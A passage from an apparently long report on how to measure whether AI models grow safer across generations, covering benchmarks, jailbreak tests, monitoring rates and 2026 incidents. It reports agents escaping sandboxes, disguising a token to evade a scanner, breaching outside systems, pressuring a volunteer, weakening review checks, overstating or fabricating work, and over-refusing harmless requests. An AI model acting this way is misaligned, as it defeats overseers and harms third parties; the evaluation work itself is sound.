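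This rule complicates comparisons between generations, because a more capable model qualifies for more tasks. Feng and colleagues therefore kept only the cases for which both generations qualified. A case is one task in one harness, the software that gives a model its tools and standing instructions. This left 719 cases for comparing Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.8. Only the older model did damage in 227 of them, only the newer one in 7, and both in 176, so the share of cases with damage fell from 56% to 25%. Of the 812 cases comparing two generations of Alibaba's Qwen model, 310 improved and 5 got worse. The same task can appear in several harnesses, so the cases aren't independent, but the differences are large enough that they would remain after any reasonable correction. Some of the benchmark's makers work at Alibaba, though the result for Claude doesn't depend on that.

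The remaining failures also happened less often. In the 176 cases where both Opus models did damage, the average share of tries that caused damage fell from 95.0% to 76.6%. The drop from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol was smaller, from 93.6% to 89.0% across the 465 cases where both did damage.

### The same judge and the same settings

Changing the judge between two models can change the measured misconduct rate even if behaviour stays the same. The four judges in ODCV-Bench were all leading models, but pairs of them agreed on whether a run was misconduct in only 86.5% to 95.1% of cases. Suppose a tester had scored an older model with GPT-5.5 and its successor with Grok 4.20, the two judges that agreed least. If the same judge found misconduct in every case where they disagreed, the rate would move by 13.5 points without any change in behaviour, nearly as much as the rise that Li and colleagues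 found for GPT. They reduced this risk by taking the median of the judges' scores and excluding each judge's scores for its own runs, but no human checked the scores.

*The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) shows what can go wrong without such precautions. Keough, an independent researcher, measured flattery in three generations of Google's Gemini on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is worst. Without special instructions, average flattery rose by 0.74 points from generation 2.0 to 2.5. The best model of generation 3.0 scored 1.42, almost the same as Gemini 2.0 Flash at 1.43. But Keough discloses that this model was also the main judge, and that the scripts could switch to another judge without logging which one scored each answer. The rise at 2.5 appeared in every resampling of the data and may well be real, but the comparison between 2.0 and 3.0 is too weak to use.

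A model's setup can affect its behavior more than a new generation does. When Keough added an instruction telling the models to put truth before agreement, average flattery fell from 2.21 to 1.16, a larger change than the one between generations. In V3AST-Bench, GLM-5.3 did damage on 28% of eligible tasks in a simple harness and on 77% in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, which tells the agent to keep going until it has fully resolved the request. Feng and colleagues describe a run in which another model noticed that a change would expose customers' data, considered stopping, and then cited Codex's instructions as a reason to go ahead.

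Even V3AST-Bench didn't fully hold the settings constant. In the simple harness, Opus 4.6 ran with extended thinking off, while Opus 4.8 could vary how much it thought. Feng and colleagues report that the share of runs with damage fell from 27% to 23% when this thinking was turned on for Opus 4.8, though another setting changed at the same time. That drop is small compared with the difference between the two generations in the same harness, where the share of tasks with damage fell from 65% to 29%. The GPT generations differed by only 7 or 8 points, so a similar effect could matter a good deal there. In Codex, GPT-5.5 ran at medium reasoning effort and GPT-5.6 Sol at low. But damage fell by about the same amount in the simple harness, where both ran at medium effort, so the mismatch probably didn't cause the drop.

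Testers sometimes can't use the same settings for both models, because the newer one may not offer the old settings. They can match the settings as closely as possible, which isolates the effect of the model, or run each model the way its users get it, which shows what users gained. Either choice is legitimate if the report states it.

### Frozen tests and renewed tests

Testers who compare generations also have to choose between a frozen test, which keeps the same items for years, and a renewed one, which gets new items or attacks for each generation. Scores on a frozen test are comparable, but the test becomes less useful over time. Its items may leak, developers fix the particular weaknesses it reveals, and good models run out of room to improve. Claude Opus 4.5 misbehaved once in ODCV-Bench and Opus 4.7 never did, so the benchmark can't measure further progress in that family. A renewed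 test stays difficult, but a change in its score may come from the new items or attacks rather than from the model.

*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) used both tests on four generations of Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models. The frozen test was 400 harmful requests from HarmBench. For the renewed test, a search program developed new attacks against each model, with the same limit on attempts for every model. Mitra ran the search three times per model with different random seeds. The table gives the success rates.

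| Test | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed requests, harmful answers only | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |
| Renewed attacks, harmful answers only | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| Renewed attacks, any answer that isn't a refusal | 59.4% | 45.5% | 68.7% | 33.9% |

On both tests, Gemma 3 is the least safe generation and Gemma 4 the safest. This agreement makes the pattern more credible, although the same model judged both tests and the search started from the same 400 requests.

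The last row shows how the first version of the study scored the attacks. It counted every answer that wasn't a refusal, including harmless ones, and so overstated harm two- to threefold. The correction didn't change the order of the generations, but comparing a rate from the first version with one from the second would have shown a large improvement that never happened. Even the corrected rates depend on a small judge model. In a sample, the judge called 46 answers harmful, and a larger model agreed on 34 of them.

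Mitra also replayed the attacks developed against each generation on the other three, and the results show how misleading a fixed set of attacks can be. Attacks developed against Gemma 3 succeeded 33.7% of the time on Gemma 3 and 2.4% of the time on Gemma 4. Reusing those attacks would suggest a fourteenfold improvement, but new attacks with the same budget show an improvement of less than threefold. The error can also go the other way. Attacks developed against Gemma 4 succeeded 12.3% of the time on Gemma 4 but no more than 6.7% of the time on Gemma 3, so a test built from them would make the safer model look worse. A set of attacks makes every model except the one it was developed against look safer than it is, as the fixed jailbreak prompts in the GPT-6 Astra card did for Astra.

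A sensible compromise is to run both a frozen test and a renewed one on the old and new models. If the new model does better on both, the claim that it is safer is well supported. If it does better only on the frozen test, the developer has probably fixed particular weaknesses without making the model much harder to attack. If it does better only on the renewed test, the attacks may have been weaker this time, and the testers need to check the search for attacks before concluding that the model improved. Running both tests takes little computing for small open models. Mitra's study took about 60 hours of computing on two graphics processors.

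When a developer has withdrawn the old model, testers sometimes link results through a model that was run on both tests. Suppose model A fails 20% of an old test and model B fails 10%, and on a new test B fails 30% and C fails 15%. Each successor halved the failure rate, so testers might estimate that C fails a quarter as often as A. Statistical offices link price indices in a similar way when they change the basket of goods. But linking assumes that an improvement on one test would have been about as large on the other. The Gemma results suggest that this assumption can be badly wrong, since the same pair of models showed a fourteenfold improvement by one measure and a less than threefold improvement by another.

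### One step and the long trend

Comparing two neighbouring generations can give a different answer from comparing models over several years. Gemma 4's attack success rate is 21 points lower than Gemma 3's but only 7 points lower than Gemma 2's, because the rate rose 14 points between Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. The overall trend from Gemma 1 to Gemma 4 is still downward. Whoever announces a model can choose the predecessor that makes the gain look larger.

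Two larger studies appear to contradict each other partly for this reason. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) tested two generations of four model families on the same 726 prompts. Professional red-teamers wrote the prompts to elicit help with illegal activity, disinformation or unethical behaviour, and half of them included an image. People gave the answers more than 82,000 harm ratings. Attacks succeeded more often on GPT-5 than on GPT-4o, and more often on Claude Sonnet 4.5 than on Sonnet 3.5. Mistral's Pixtral improved but remained the worst of the four, and Qwen changed little.

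The sizes of these changes are unreliable because Ford and colleagues give inconsistent figures. They say that attack success rose by 8% for GPT and 10% for Claude, but their rates for the two phases show GPT going from about 5% to 27% and Claude from under 3% to almost 20%. They also report a small fall for GPT on prompts without images, but the rates for the two phases show a sixfold rise. Both sets of figures still show that GPT and Claude got worse and Pixtral got better.

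The panel of raters also changed, from 17 people to 12. Harsher raters in the second phase could make every model look worse, but they could hardly make Pixtral look better, so the change in raters can't explain the whole pattern.

Nakao and Takemoto (2026) report much more encouraging results in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*. They gave 72 models, released between January 2024 and April 2026, control of a simulated hospital robot and 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm. On average, the models violated medical ethics in 54.4% of cases, with a range from 6.3% to 98.1%. Newer models tended to have lower violation rates, with a Spearman correlation between release date and violation rate of −0.61 overall, −0.40 among closed models and −0.46 among open-weight ones. Among 45 open-weight models, a later release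 date was still associated with fewer violations after adjustment for size. Violation rates fell steadily for Claude and GPT but less regularly for Gemini and Qwen.

This is evidence of a trend, but it doesn't show that any particular model was safer than its predecessor. The study didn't match models with their predecessors, and many successors could have been worse even with a correlation of −0.61. The trend also starts from a low level of safety, since GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model still in the sample, violated medical ethics in 93.3% of cases.

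### Why the results differ

The studies tested different kinds of safety. A request to push a patient out of bed is openly harmful, and developers have trained models for years to refuse such requests. In ODCV-Bench, nobody asks the agent to do anything wrong. The agent has to notice that it can only hit the target by cheating, and then accept missing it. A model can learn to refuse harmful requests without learning to do this. But when asked afterwards to judge their own misconduct, seven of the eleven models that had misbehaved called at least 82% of their bad runs unethical.

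V3AST-Bench also shows that gains differ by type of attack. From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, the share of cases with damage fell by about 21 percentage points when the danger was in the user's request, but by about 40 when an attacker had hidden it in the material the agent was working on. GPT-5.6 Sol still did much worse on hidden attacks than when the danger was in the user's request.

Changes in how readily models refuse may explain part of the rest. The newer GPT and Claude models in Ford and colleagues' study refused outright far less often than the older ones, and a model that answers more has more chances to say something harmful. In the hospital robot study, Nakao and Takemoto rewrote each instruction into a harmless version, and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% of these. Among the seven Claude models, those with fewer violations strongly tended to refuse harmless instructions more often (a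 correlation of −0.89). More frequent refusal may therefore account for some of the progress in this study, and less frequent refusal for some of the decline in Ford and colleagues' study.

Chance also accounts for some disagreement. Mitra's three searches against Gemma 2, each with a different seed, succeeded 9.7% to 30.6% of the time, so one search could have made it look either twice as safe as it is or nearly as bad as Gemma 3. All three results for Gemma 3 were higher than all three for Gemma 2. But six results can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways, and 2 of those splits are this extreme, so chance alone would produce one 10% of the time, the lowest rate possible with three seeds per model. With five seeds each, there are 252 splits and the lowest rate is 0.8%. Gemma 3 also differs from Gemma 2 in size and can process images, so even a certain result wouldn't show what caused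 the regression.

The studies measured different properties in different model families, over different steps from one model to the next, so it would be a mistake to count how many found progress. They are compatible with the fairly modest reading that models have become better at refusing openly harmful requests since 2024 and some recent coding agents have become much harder to lead into causing damage, but that neither improvement reliably carries over to every new release or to behaviour under pressure to hit a target.

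### How much work it takes to break a safeguard

An attack success rate is uninformative if a determined attacker always succeeds. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published on 18 December 2025 (UK government, *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet*, 2025), summarises two years of government tests on more than 30 leading systems. The institute's testers found a universal jailbreak, a single attack that works across a range of harmful requests, for every system they tested. Once jailbroken, the systems answered almost as accurately as a similar model without safeguards. Judged by whether attacks succeed, the safeguards had not improved.

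The time the attacks took leads to a different conclusion. The institute compares two leading systems released six months apart, both tested on requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. Breaking the second took more than 7 hours and a new attack. That is a real gain even though both systems eventually failed, because attackers now need more skill and patience, and the developer has longer to notice them and close their accounts.

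The size of the gain is much less certain than the "40-fold improvement" reported in the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, because that figure rests on a single time for each system. If we assume, as a simplification, that an attack is equally likely to succeed in every minute of testing, two single times with a ratio of 42 are compatible with a true ratio anywhere from about 1.1 to 1,600. The need for a new attack is better evidence of progress than the ratio is.

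The press release also says that the time rose "between model generations". The institute's own report describes the two only as leading systems and doesn't say whether one company made both. It also shows that recent systems from different developers take very different amounts of time to break, so part of the 40-fold difference may come from comparing different companies.

The time needed to develop an attack also depends on who develops it. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer than 7 hours. The testers had six more months of practice by the second test, which would make the improvement look smaller than it was. Better automated tools would shorten the time for any system, including one whose safeguards hadn't changed. The time needed to discover an attack is also different from the time needed to copy it. The first system was broken in 10 minutes because somebody else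 had already discovered the attack. A complete measure of effort would include how quickly the developer blocks an attack once it is public.

A fair comparison of effort would follow the same rules as a comparison of scores. One team would attack the old and new systems in the same weeks, with the same tools, harmful requests and definition of success. It would vary which system it attacked first, because experience with one helps with the other. It would also set a time limit in advance and report a failure as "no success in 40 hours", since dropping failed attempts would make strong safeguards look weaker than they are. Such a comparison still wouldn't show whether the answers attackers obtain are accurate or whether a novice could use them, as the institute points out about its own comparison.

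Protection is also uneven. The UK AI Security Institute found that jailbreaks for other kinds of misuse were often much easier to find than jailbreaks for biological misuse on the same model, and that some systems answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak. Basic attacks that anyone could find worked on some recent systems. The institute found almost no relation between a system's general ability and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097), and thinks how much work the developer puts into defences matters most. A longer time to find a jailbreak for one system and one kind of harm therefore can't show that a company's safeguards have improved overall.

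It supports a claim about the industry even less, because an attacker can choose the weakest system that is good enough. Suppose three systems could all help with the same attack and take 7 hours, 2 hours and 10 minutes to break. If the first took 14 hours instead, the attacker would still need only 10 minutes. Open-weight models make this worse because their safeguards are easily removed, and the institute put them only four to eight months behind the best closed models. On those figures, strong safeguards on the leading systems mainly delay the point when a new dangerous ability becomes easily and widely available, which gives defenders a few months to prepare. The report covers systems released up to October 2025, almost a year before GPT-6 Astra, so its times are weak evidence of how hard today's safeguards are to break.

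## Evidence from use: monitoring, incidents and users' reports

A test covers only the situations its makers thought of. In real use, people bring their own tasks, mistakes have real consequences, and the inputs give a model fewer signs of a test, although it sometimes still treats them as one. Real use therefore reveals failures that nobody anticipated.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an incident with a model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI gave the model a task from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only on the company's internal chat. Instead, the model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and used it to submit the results on GitHub, the public code-sharing site where contest entrants normally submit theirs. Earlier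 models had given up when the sandbox stopped them, and OpenAI's pre-release tests hadn't captured failures of this kind.

The drawback of evidence from use is that nobody controls the tasks. If people start giving agents riskier work, failures will rise even if the model stays the same. Many failures also go unseen, so the reported failure rate depends on how well people looked for them.

### How a monitoring rate is produced

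A rate such as "12 serious actions per million" takes four steps to produce. The numbers here are invented:

1. The developer chooses a unit and draws a sample, say 5 million agent actions from one month of use.
2. An automated monitor, usually another AI model, goes through the sample and flags 2,000 actions.
3. People read 500 of the flagged actions, picked at random, and confirm that 15 of them (3%) are serious.
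4. The developer scales up. If 3% of the 2,000 flagged actions are serious, that makes 60 in 5 million, or 12 per million.

With only fifteen confirmed cases, chance can change the measured rate a lot. The 95% interval runs from about 7 to 20 per million, so a rate of 9 the next month wouldn't show that anything had improved.

The unit used to report an incident rate also matters. Suppose an agent does something serious 10 times per million actions. The chance of at least one such act is 0.1% in a session of 100 actions and 4.9% in a session of 5,000. A developer could therefore report the same rate per action for two models even though sessions with a serious act were almost fifty times as common with the longer-running one.

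Some failures don't show up in any single action. OpenAI's long-running model once tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem, and a scanner blocked it after detecting an authentication token, a kind of digital key. The model then split the key into two disguised fragments and reassembled it when the program ran. Each step could look acceptable on its own. OpenAI now uses a monitor that reads the whole run and can pause it. This is sensible, but it means failure counts from before and after the change aren't comparable.

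Outsiders can also calculate rates if they have transcripts. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, some from the public collection SWE-chat and others from the researchers' own work. Claude Opus 5 judged each session against a written rubric. GPT-5.6 Sol then argued as strongly as it could for the agent's innocence in every session marked severe, and could overturn the verdict. The researchers read the disagreements and revised the rubric.

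The researchers found severe monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens a check on its own work, in 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions. In 1.8%, the agent severely oversold what it had done. One agent removed the rule that another person must review a change, merged its own change, and then restored the rule. The researchers mainly tried to avoid false accusations and marked a case severe only if the transcript alone proved it, so they probably missed some.

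### Correcting for missed cases

If a monitor catches only some of the serious actions, the confirmed rate is too low. Dividing by the detection rate, the share of real cases that the monitor catches, corrects it:

true rate = confirmed rate / detection rate

Suppose a monitor finds 12 cases per million for an old model and catches 60% of all cases. The true rate is 12 / 0.6 = 20 per million. For the new model, it finds 9 per million but catches only 30% of cases, so the true rate is 9 / 0.3 = 30 per million. The true rate rose by half, although the reported rate fell by a quarter.

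GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's internal coding tasks, but missed cases may explain part of the difference because Astra's written reasoning reveals less. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability. If the flagging rules caught 60% of Sol's misbehaviour and only 30% of Astra's, the two models misbehaved about equally often. If they caught 60% of Sol's and more than 30% of Astra's, Astra misbehaved less. Determining whether Astra improved requires a detection rate for each model.

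Astra probably misbehaved less than Sol on those coding tasks, but by less than the halved count suggests. OpenAI can reasonably reply that Astra evaded its monitors mostly when told to, and that it did better than Sol on alignment tests. The company also found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, so evasion may be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. But the card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, also reports a decrease on OpenAI's standard monitorability tests.

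### Measuring the detection rate with planted cases

Nobody can directly count the cases that a monitor missed. Reviewing a random sample of the actions it didn't flag is impractical when failures are rare. In the first example, the monitor misses 8 cases per million actions, so people would have to read about 125,000 unflagged actions to expect to find one missed case.

Testers therefore slip transcripts known to contain misbehaviour into the monitor's normal workload and measure the share it catches. If it catches 60 of 100 planted for the old model, the 95% interval for the detection rate is roughly 50% to 69%, so 12 confirmed cases per million correspond to a true rate between 17 and 24 per million. If it catches 30 of 100 planted for the new model, 9 confirmed cases per million correspond to a true rate between 23 and 41. With 100 planted cases per model, the two ranges just overlap,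 even before allowing for chance variation in the counts of 12 and 9.

It is harder to tell whether planted cases resemble natural ones. OpenAI used real failures instead, replaying a small set of situations in which its long-running model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, though OpenAI gives no figure, and it judged all the misses to be of low severity. One miss was a command to kill every process that the model had permission to kill on a shared machine. A timeout stopped the command before it ran, so its low severity rating shouldn't count as evidence that the safeguards work.

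Anthropic also tested its monitors on real cases in which Claude models had broken into outside organisations' systems. According to Anthropic, the classifiers that block dangerous autonomous actions in its products would have stopped two of the three main incidents. With so few incidents, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 9% to 99%. A different monitor, which reads the model's reasoning after the fact, missed only the incident that Anthropic considers the most concerning, which involved Claude Mythos 5. That model's reasoning included an argument that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated the argument as correct.

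Detection rates measured on planted cases are probably higher than the rates for real misbehavior. A model that testers have told to misbehave may describe its plan plainly, while a model that has rationalized its misbehavior writes reasoning that looks innocent. Detection rates can also differ between mild and severe cases, which an average hides. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has begun attacking companies' internal monitors to look for such gaps, according to July 2026 entries on its blog.

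A second source of detections gives another estimate of the total number of cases. Suppose the monitor confirms 12 cases in a million actions, users independently report 10, and 6 appear on both lists. Users caught half of what the monitor found, so if they are equally good at catching everything else, the total is 10 / 0.5 = 20. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. The estimate is too low if both sources miss the same cases, as they will when a model hides its mistakes well.

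### What an incident proves

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. The agents compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems as well as Hugging Face's. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to an internal research model with reduced safeguards.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In one incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software, and 15 real systems ran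 it.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes another case from that month. AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. One agent invented several identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code.

A single incident of this kind is enough to refute a claim that agents never leave their test environment or never try to deceive strangers unprompted. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* rightly notes that two companies' disclosures in nine days don't establish an industry pattern, but that the risk is no longer hypothetical.

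Anthropic's three incidents don't prove a trend. They involved three models, and only the newest stopped by itself once it realised that its target was real. In July the company said this was consistent with more advanced models responding better, but warned that it needed more tests. By September it had rerun the newest model from various points in the transcript, and the model went on attacking in most of the reruns. The apparent progress rested on a single run, in which the model's good behaviour may have been luck.

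To compare models properly, Anthropic built a simulation of the PyPI case. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 in roughly 30%. This is much better evidence of improvement, but it is not conclusive. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to the real world.

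In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. A gap this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time if the runs were independent, but they weren't. One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used, and a single line of activity produced most of the 19 actions that AISI catalogued. Some runs also had faulty instructions that made the task look impossible without breaking the rules. The gap suggests that Mythos 5 was more prone to unsanctioned action, but the runs don't show by how much.

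In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carries out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that Astra stays within its authorised scope more reliably than Sol. But the tests differ, and both results could be right if Astra behaves better on ordinary work and worse on hacking tasks.

### Live use and tests that reached real systems

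All three summer events took place during cybersecurity tests with at least some safeguards off. Hugging Face was a real victim, but no customer was using the agents that attacked it. AISI stresses that the public can't access the models in the configurations it tested.

Such events are therefore weak evidence when the claim is about a product. Anthropic found that the safeguards it ships with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents, and the contents list of OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* makes a similar claim about the guardrails OpenAI uses in production. In both cases, a company with a stake in the result checked its safeguards against attacks it already knew about, which are easier to stop than new ones.

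The same events are strong evidence about a developer's conduct, because the developer is responsible for containing dangerous tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out. The setting matters little for a claim about total harm, since a stolen password does its owner the same harm whether it was taken by a product or a prototype.

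Failures in ordinary use need a separate count from failures in tests. They include those in the coding sessions and those of customers' agents running with safeguards on. If a developer combines the two counts, moving its tests onto a properly sealed network would lower the total without any change in the models. Anthropic believes its incidents wouldn't have happened on an isolated network.

### Why incident counts mislead

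The AISI case could enter a tally as 1 incident, 10 runs or 19 actions. The AI Incident Database's *Supply chains* page lists it as one incident with four reports. The choice matters even more when somebody divides by the amount of use. The rates in this table all come from the sources above:

| Count | Out of | Rate per million |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 6 runs with a breach, as known in July | 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet | 43 |
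| Anthropic's 7 runs with a breach, as known in September | about 481 million transcripts of many kinds | 0.015 |
| AISI's 10 runs with unsanctioned action | 122 runs of a hard hacking task with internet access | 82,000 |
| Sessions with severe monitor evasion | SWE-chat coding sessions | 19,000 |

The first two rows count nearly the same events, but the second rate is almost 3,000 times lower because it is calculated over far more transcripts. Anthropic widened its search after finding that the first one had missed a set of transcripts, including a breach from January. About 98% of the 481 million transcripts in the wider search showed no sign of internet access, so they could hardly have contained a breach. A failure rate is useful only if it is calculated over cases where that failure could have happened.

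Even with the right unit, the number of reported incidents is a product of four things:

reported incidents = exposure × failure rate × detection rate × share disclosed

Suppose that, from one year to the next, use of AI doubles and the failure rate per task halves, so the actual number of incidents stays the same. If companies also go from detecting 20% of incidents to detecting 60%, and from disclosing half of those they detect to disclosing all of them, reported incidents rise sixfold even though each task is half as likely to fail.

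Several of these factors changed at once in 2026. In August, OpenAI kept a significant number of workloads paused until it could move them to more secure systems, which lowers exposure, and expanded its monitoring of models' reasoning, which raises detection. Disclosures also prompted further disclosures, as when OpenAI's led Anthropic to begin its search two days later. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood*, was right that reports of incidents had risen sharply, but we can't tell from them how much the behaviour itself had increased.

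Incident dates can also mislead. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack emerged more than two months before it. OpenAI asked the outside investigators METR and Redwood Research to look only at July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so their analysis can't trace how the behaviour grew. In the OECD's monitor of AI incidents in the news, the entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is dated September 1, although the events began months earlier, so a chart of entries by date would place them too late.

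The OECD monitor also sorts events into incidents and hazards partly by the harm that a news article describes. OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) notes in its reasoning that the news article described no actual harm. A later article about the same event could change the label.

Near misses are even harder to classify. On November 18, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The agent never ran them. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from training the model to resist prompt injection. If so, work on one safety property caused a failure in another, which a count of harms would miss.

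The total number of incidents depends mostly on who is counting. *Scoop: Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes. According to Inc. Russia, California sued OpenAI on November 16 and cited at least 80 cyber incidents, most of which had never become public. OpenAI rejects the accusation that it systematically neglects safety and argues that every large developer faces these risks. Episodes under investigation, incidents alleged in court and incidents that a company chose to announce are three separate counts, and laws requiring developers to report incidents would create a fourth.

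Attention to AI can also lead people to blame it for incidents it had nothing to do with. After outages hit Microsoft, the US aviation regulator and JPMorgan Chase in November, the US homeland security secretary said a contact believed that "SI", or superintelligence, could be responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigations pointed to a network-capacity problem, a router installation and a software bug.

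### Reports from users and outside researchers

People outside the company are sometimes the first to notice a failure. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, three days before OpenAI detected unusual activity. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so. In AISI's case, a volunteer maintainer refused the malicious code. But the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed that Claude had been inside their systems.

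Users' reports are most valuable for work that nobody thought to test. In one session from the coding study, an agent had to interview a user and record the answers for other agents to rely on. The interview tool was broken and returned 16 empty replies. The agent made up an answer for each, saved these as the user's decisions, and presented a summary. The user found out because the summary described choices they had never made. A developer could turn this session into a test, and much of the value of users' reports comes from making such tests possible.

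Rates from these reports are harder to use. One user accounted for almost half of the severe monitor evasion in the study, possibly because that person's projects had explicit review rules for an agent to break. Monitor evasion can only happen in sessions that have checks, so if only a quarter of the sessions had one, the rate among those would be 7.6%, four times the published figure. Different people also used different models for different work, so the researchers warn against using their data to compare models.

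Public reports are an even more selective sample. People post about surprising failures but rarely about tasks that went well, and they post more when a model is new or in the news. Failures that mislead the user, however, are underreported. Someone who believes an agent's false claim that all the tests passed doesn't know there is a failure to report, so a model that exaggerates its success more convincingly will attract fewer complaints.

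Outside researchers can reduce these problems by following the same people over time. They could recruit a few hundred developers, collect all their sessions with consent, and count only those in which the agent had a check to evade. Using the same rubric and judge for every session would keep the scoring constant. When a new model comes out, the researchers could assign it to a random half of the tasks to separate its effect from changes in the work. The coding study began with anecdotes, including the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's account of misbehaving coding agents. Its rubrics are published, so other researchers could start from those.

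## Combining unlike evidence into one judgement

A developer comparing two models may have a refusal score, a red-team result, a monitoring rate and a few incident reports, all in different units. To reach a single judgement, the developer can average them into an index or write a safety case, which keeps the results separate and argues from them to a conclusion. Some safety engineers also assign a probability to that conclusion. An index is useful for quickly comparing many companies, while a safety case is better suited to a decision about one system. Probabilities are more useful for finding weak points in an argument than for stating how safe a system is.

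### Averages and weakest results

An index puts every result on a common scale and averages them. In this invented example, each score is the percentage of test items on which a model behaved safely:

| Property | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmful requests | 70 | 95 |
| Resists prompt injection | 75 | 95 |
| Stays within its authorised scope | 80 | 50 |
| **Average** | 75 | 80 |
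| **Weakest result** | 70 | 50 |

The average rises by five points even though the new model leaves its authorised scope two and a half times as often. The ranking also depends on the weights. If scope counts for half and the other two properties for a quarter each, the old model scores 76.25 and the new one 72.5. The models tie when scope has 43% of the weight, and measurement can't determine whether scope should count for more or less than that.

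Reporting the weakest result makes the problem visible. It especially suits security, because an attacker can choose where to attack. But the lowest of several scores is partly bad luck. If ten tests have the same true pass rate, the lowest score will on average be about 1.5 standard errors below it, so a developer who runs more tests will tend to report a worse weakest result. Choosing the tests in advance and running both models on all of them removes this bias from the comparison. A claim of progress also needs to report the largest drop on any test, because the weakest result can rise from 40 to 45 while another falls from 95 to 60.

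The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index combines grades in several categories into one overall grade. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies for the summer 2026 edition in six categories: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+, yet the institute judged that all nine companies were failing on existential threats. If that meant an F and the categories counted equally, Anthropic would have needed about a B-minus on average in the other five. The C+ alone doesn't reveal this difference between categories.

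The grades also mix what companies do with what they disclose. Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek didn't answer the institute's survey, so their low grades may partly reflect missing information. Mistral, which came last, says the framework doesn't suit its open models. Changes in rank are even harder to interpret. Meta rose two places to fourth, but a company can rise without improving if its rivals get worse.

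The institute's detailed findings are more useful than its grades. The South Korean newspaper Seoul Shinmun reported in July 2026 that, according to the institute, the four highest-ranked companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had recently weakened or dropped the "red lines" at which they had promised to stop development. Unlike a grade of C+, this finding shows the direction of change, and anyone can check it against the companies' published policies.

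### Building a safety case

Safety engineers often write a safety case in terms of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, and evidence is data such as test results. An argument explains why the evidence, or a set of narrower claims, supports the claim above it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies and identifies seven types of evidence for such cases. It also describes a "marginal" claim, that a system is at least as safe as its previous version. The claim that AI is getting safer is stronger, because a system can be at least as safe as its previous version without having improved.

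Here is a small safety case for a progress claim:

> In ordinary coding work, with the same tools and permissions, the new model is less likely than the old one to take unauthorised actions.

It rests on three narrower claims:

1. The new model takes unauthorised actions less often when both models do the same test tasks.
2. It also takes them less often in real use, after correction for cases that the monitors missed.
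3. The fall doesn't come from the new model recognising tests or hiding its actions better.

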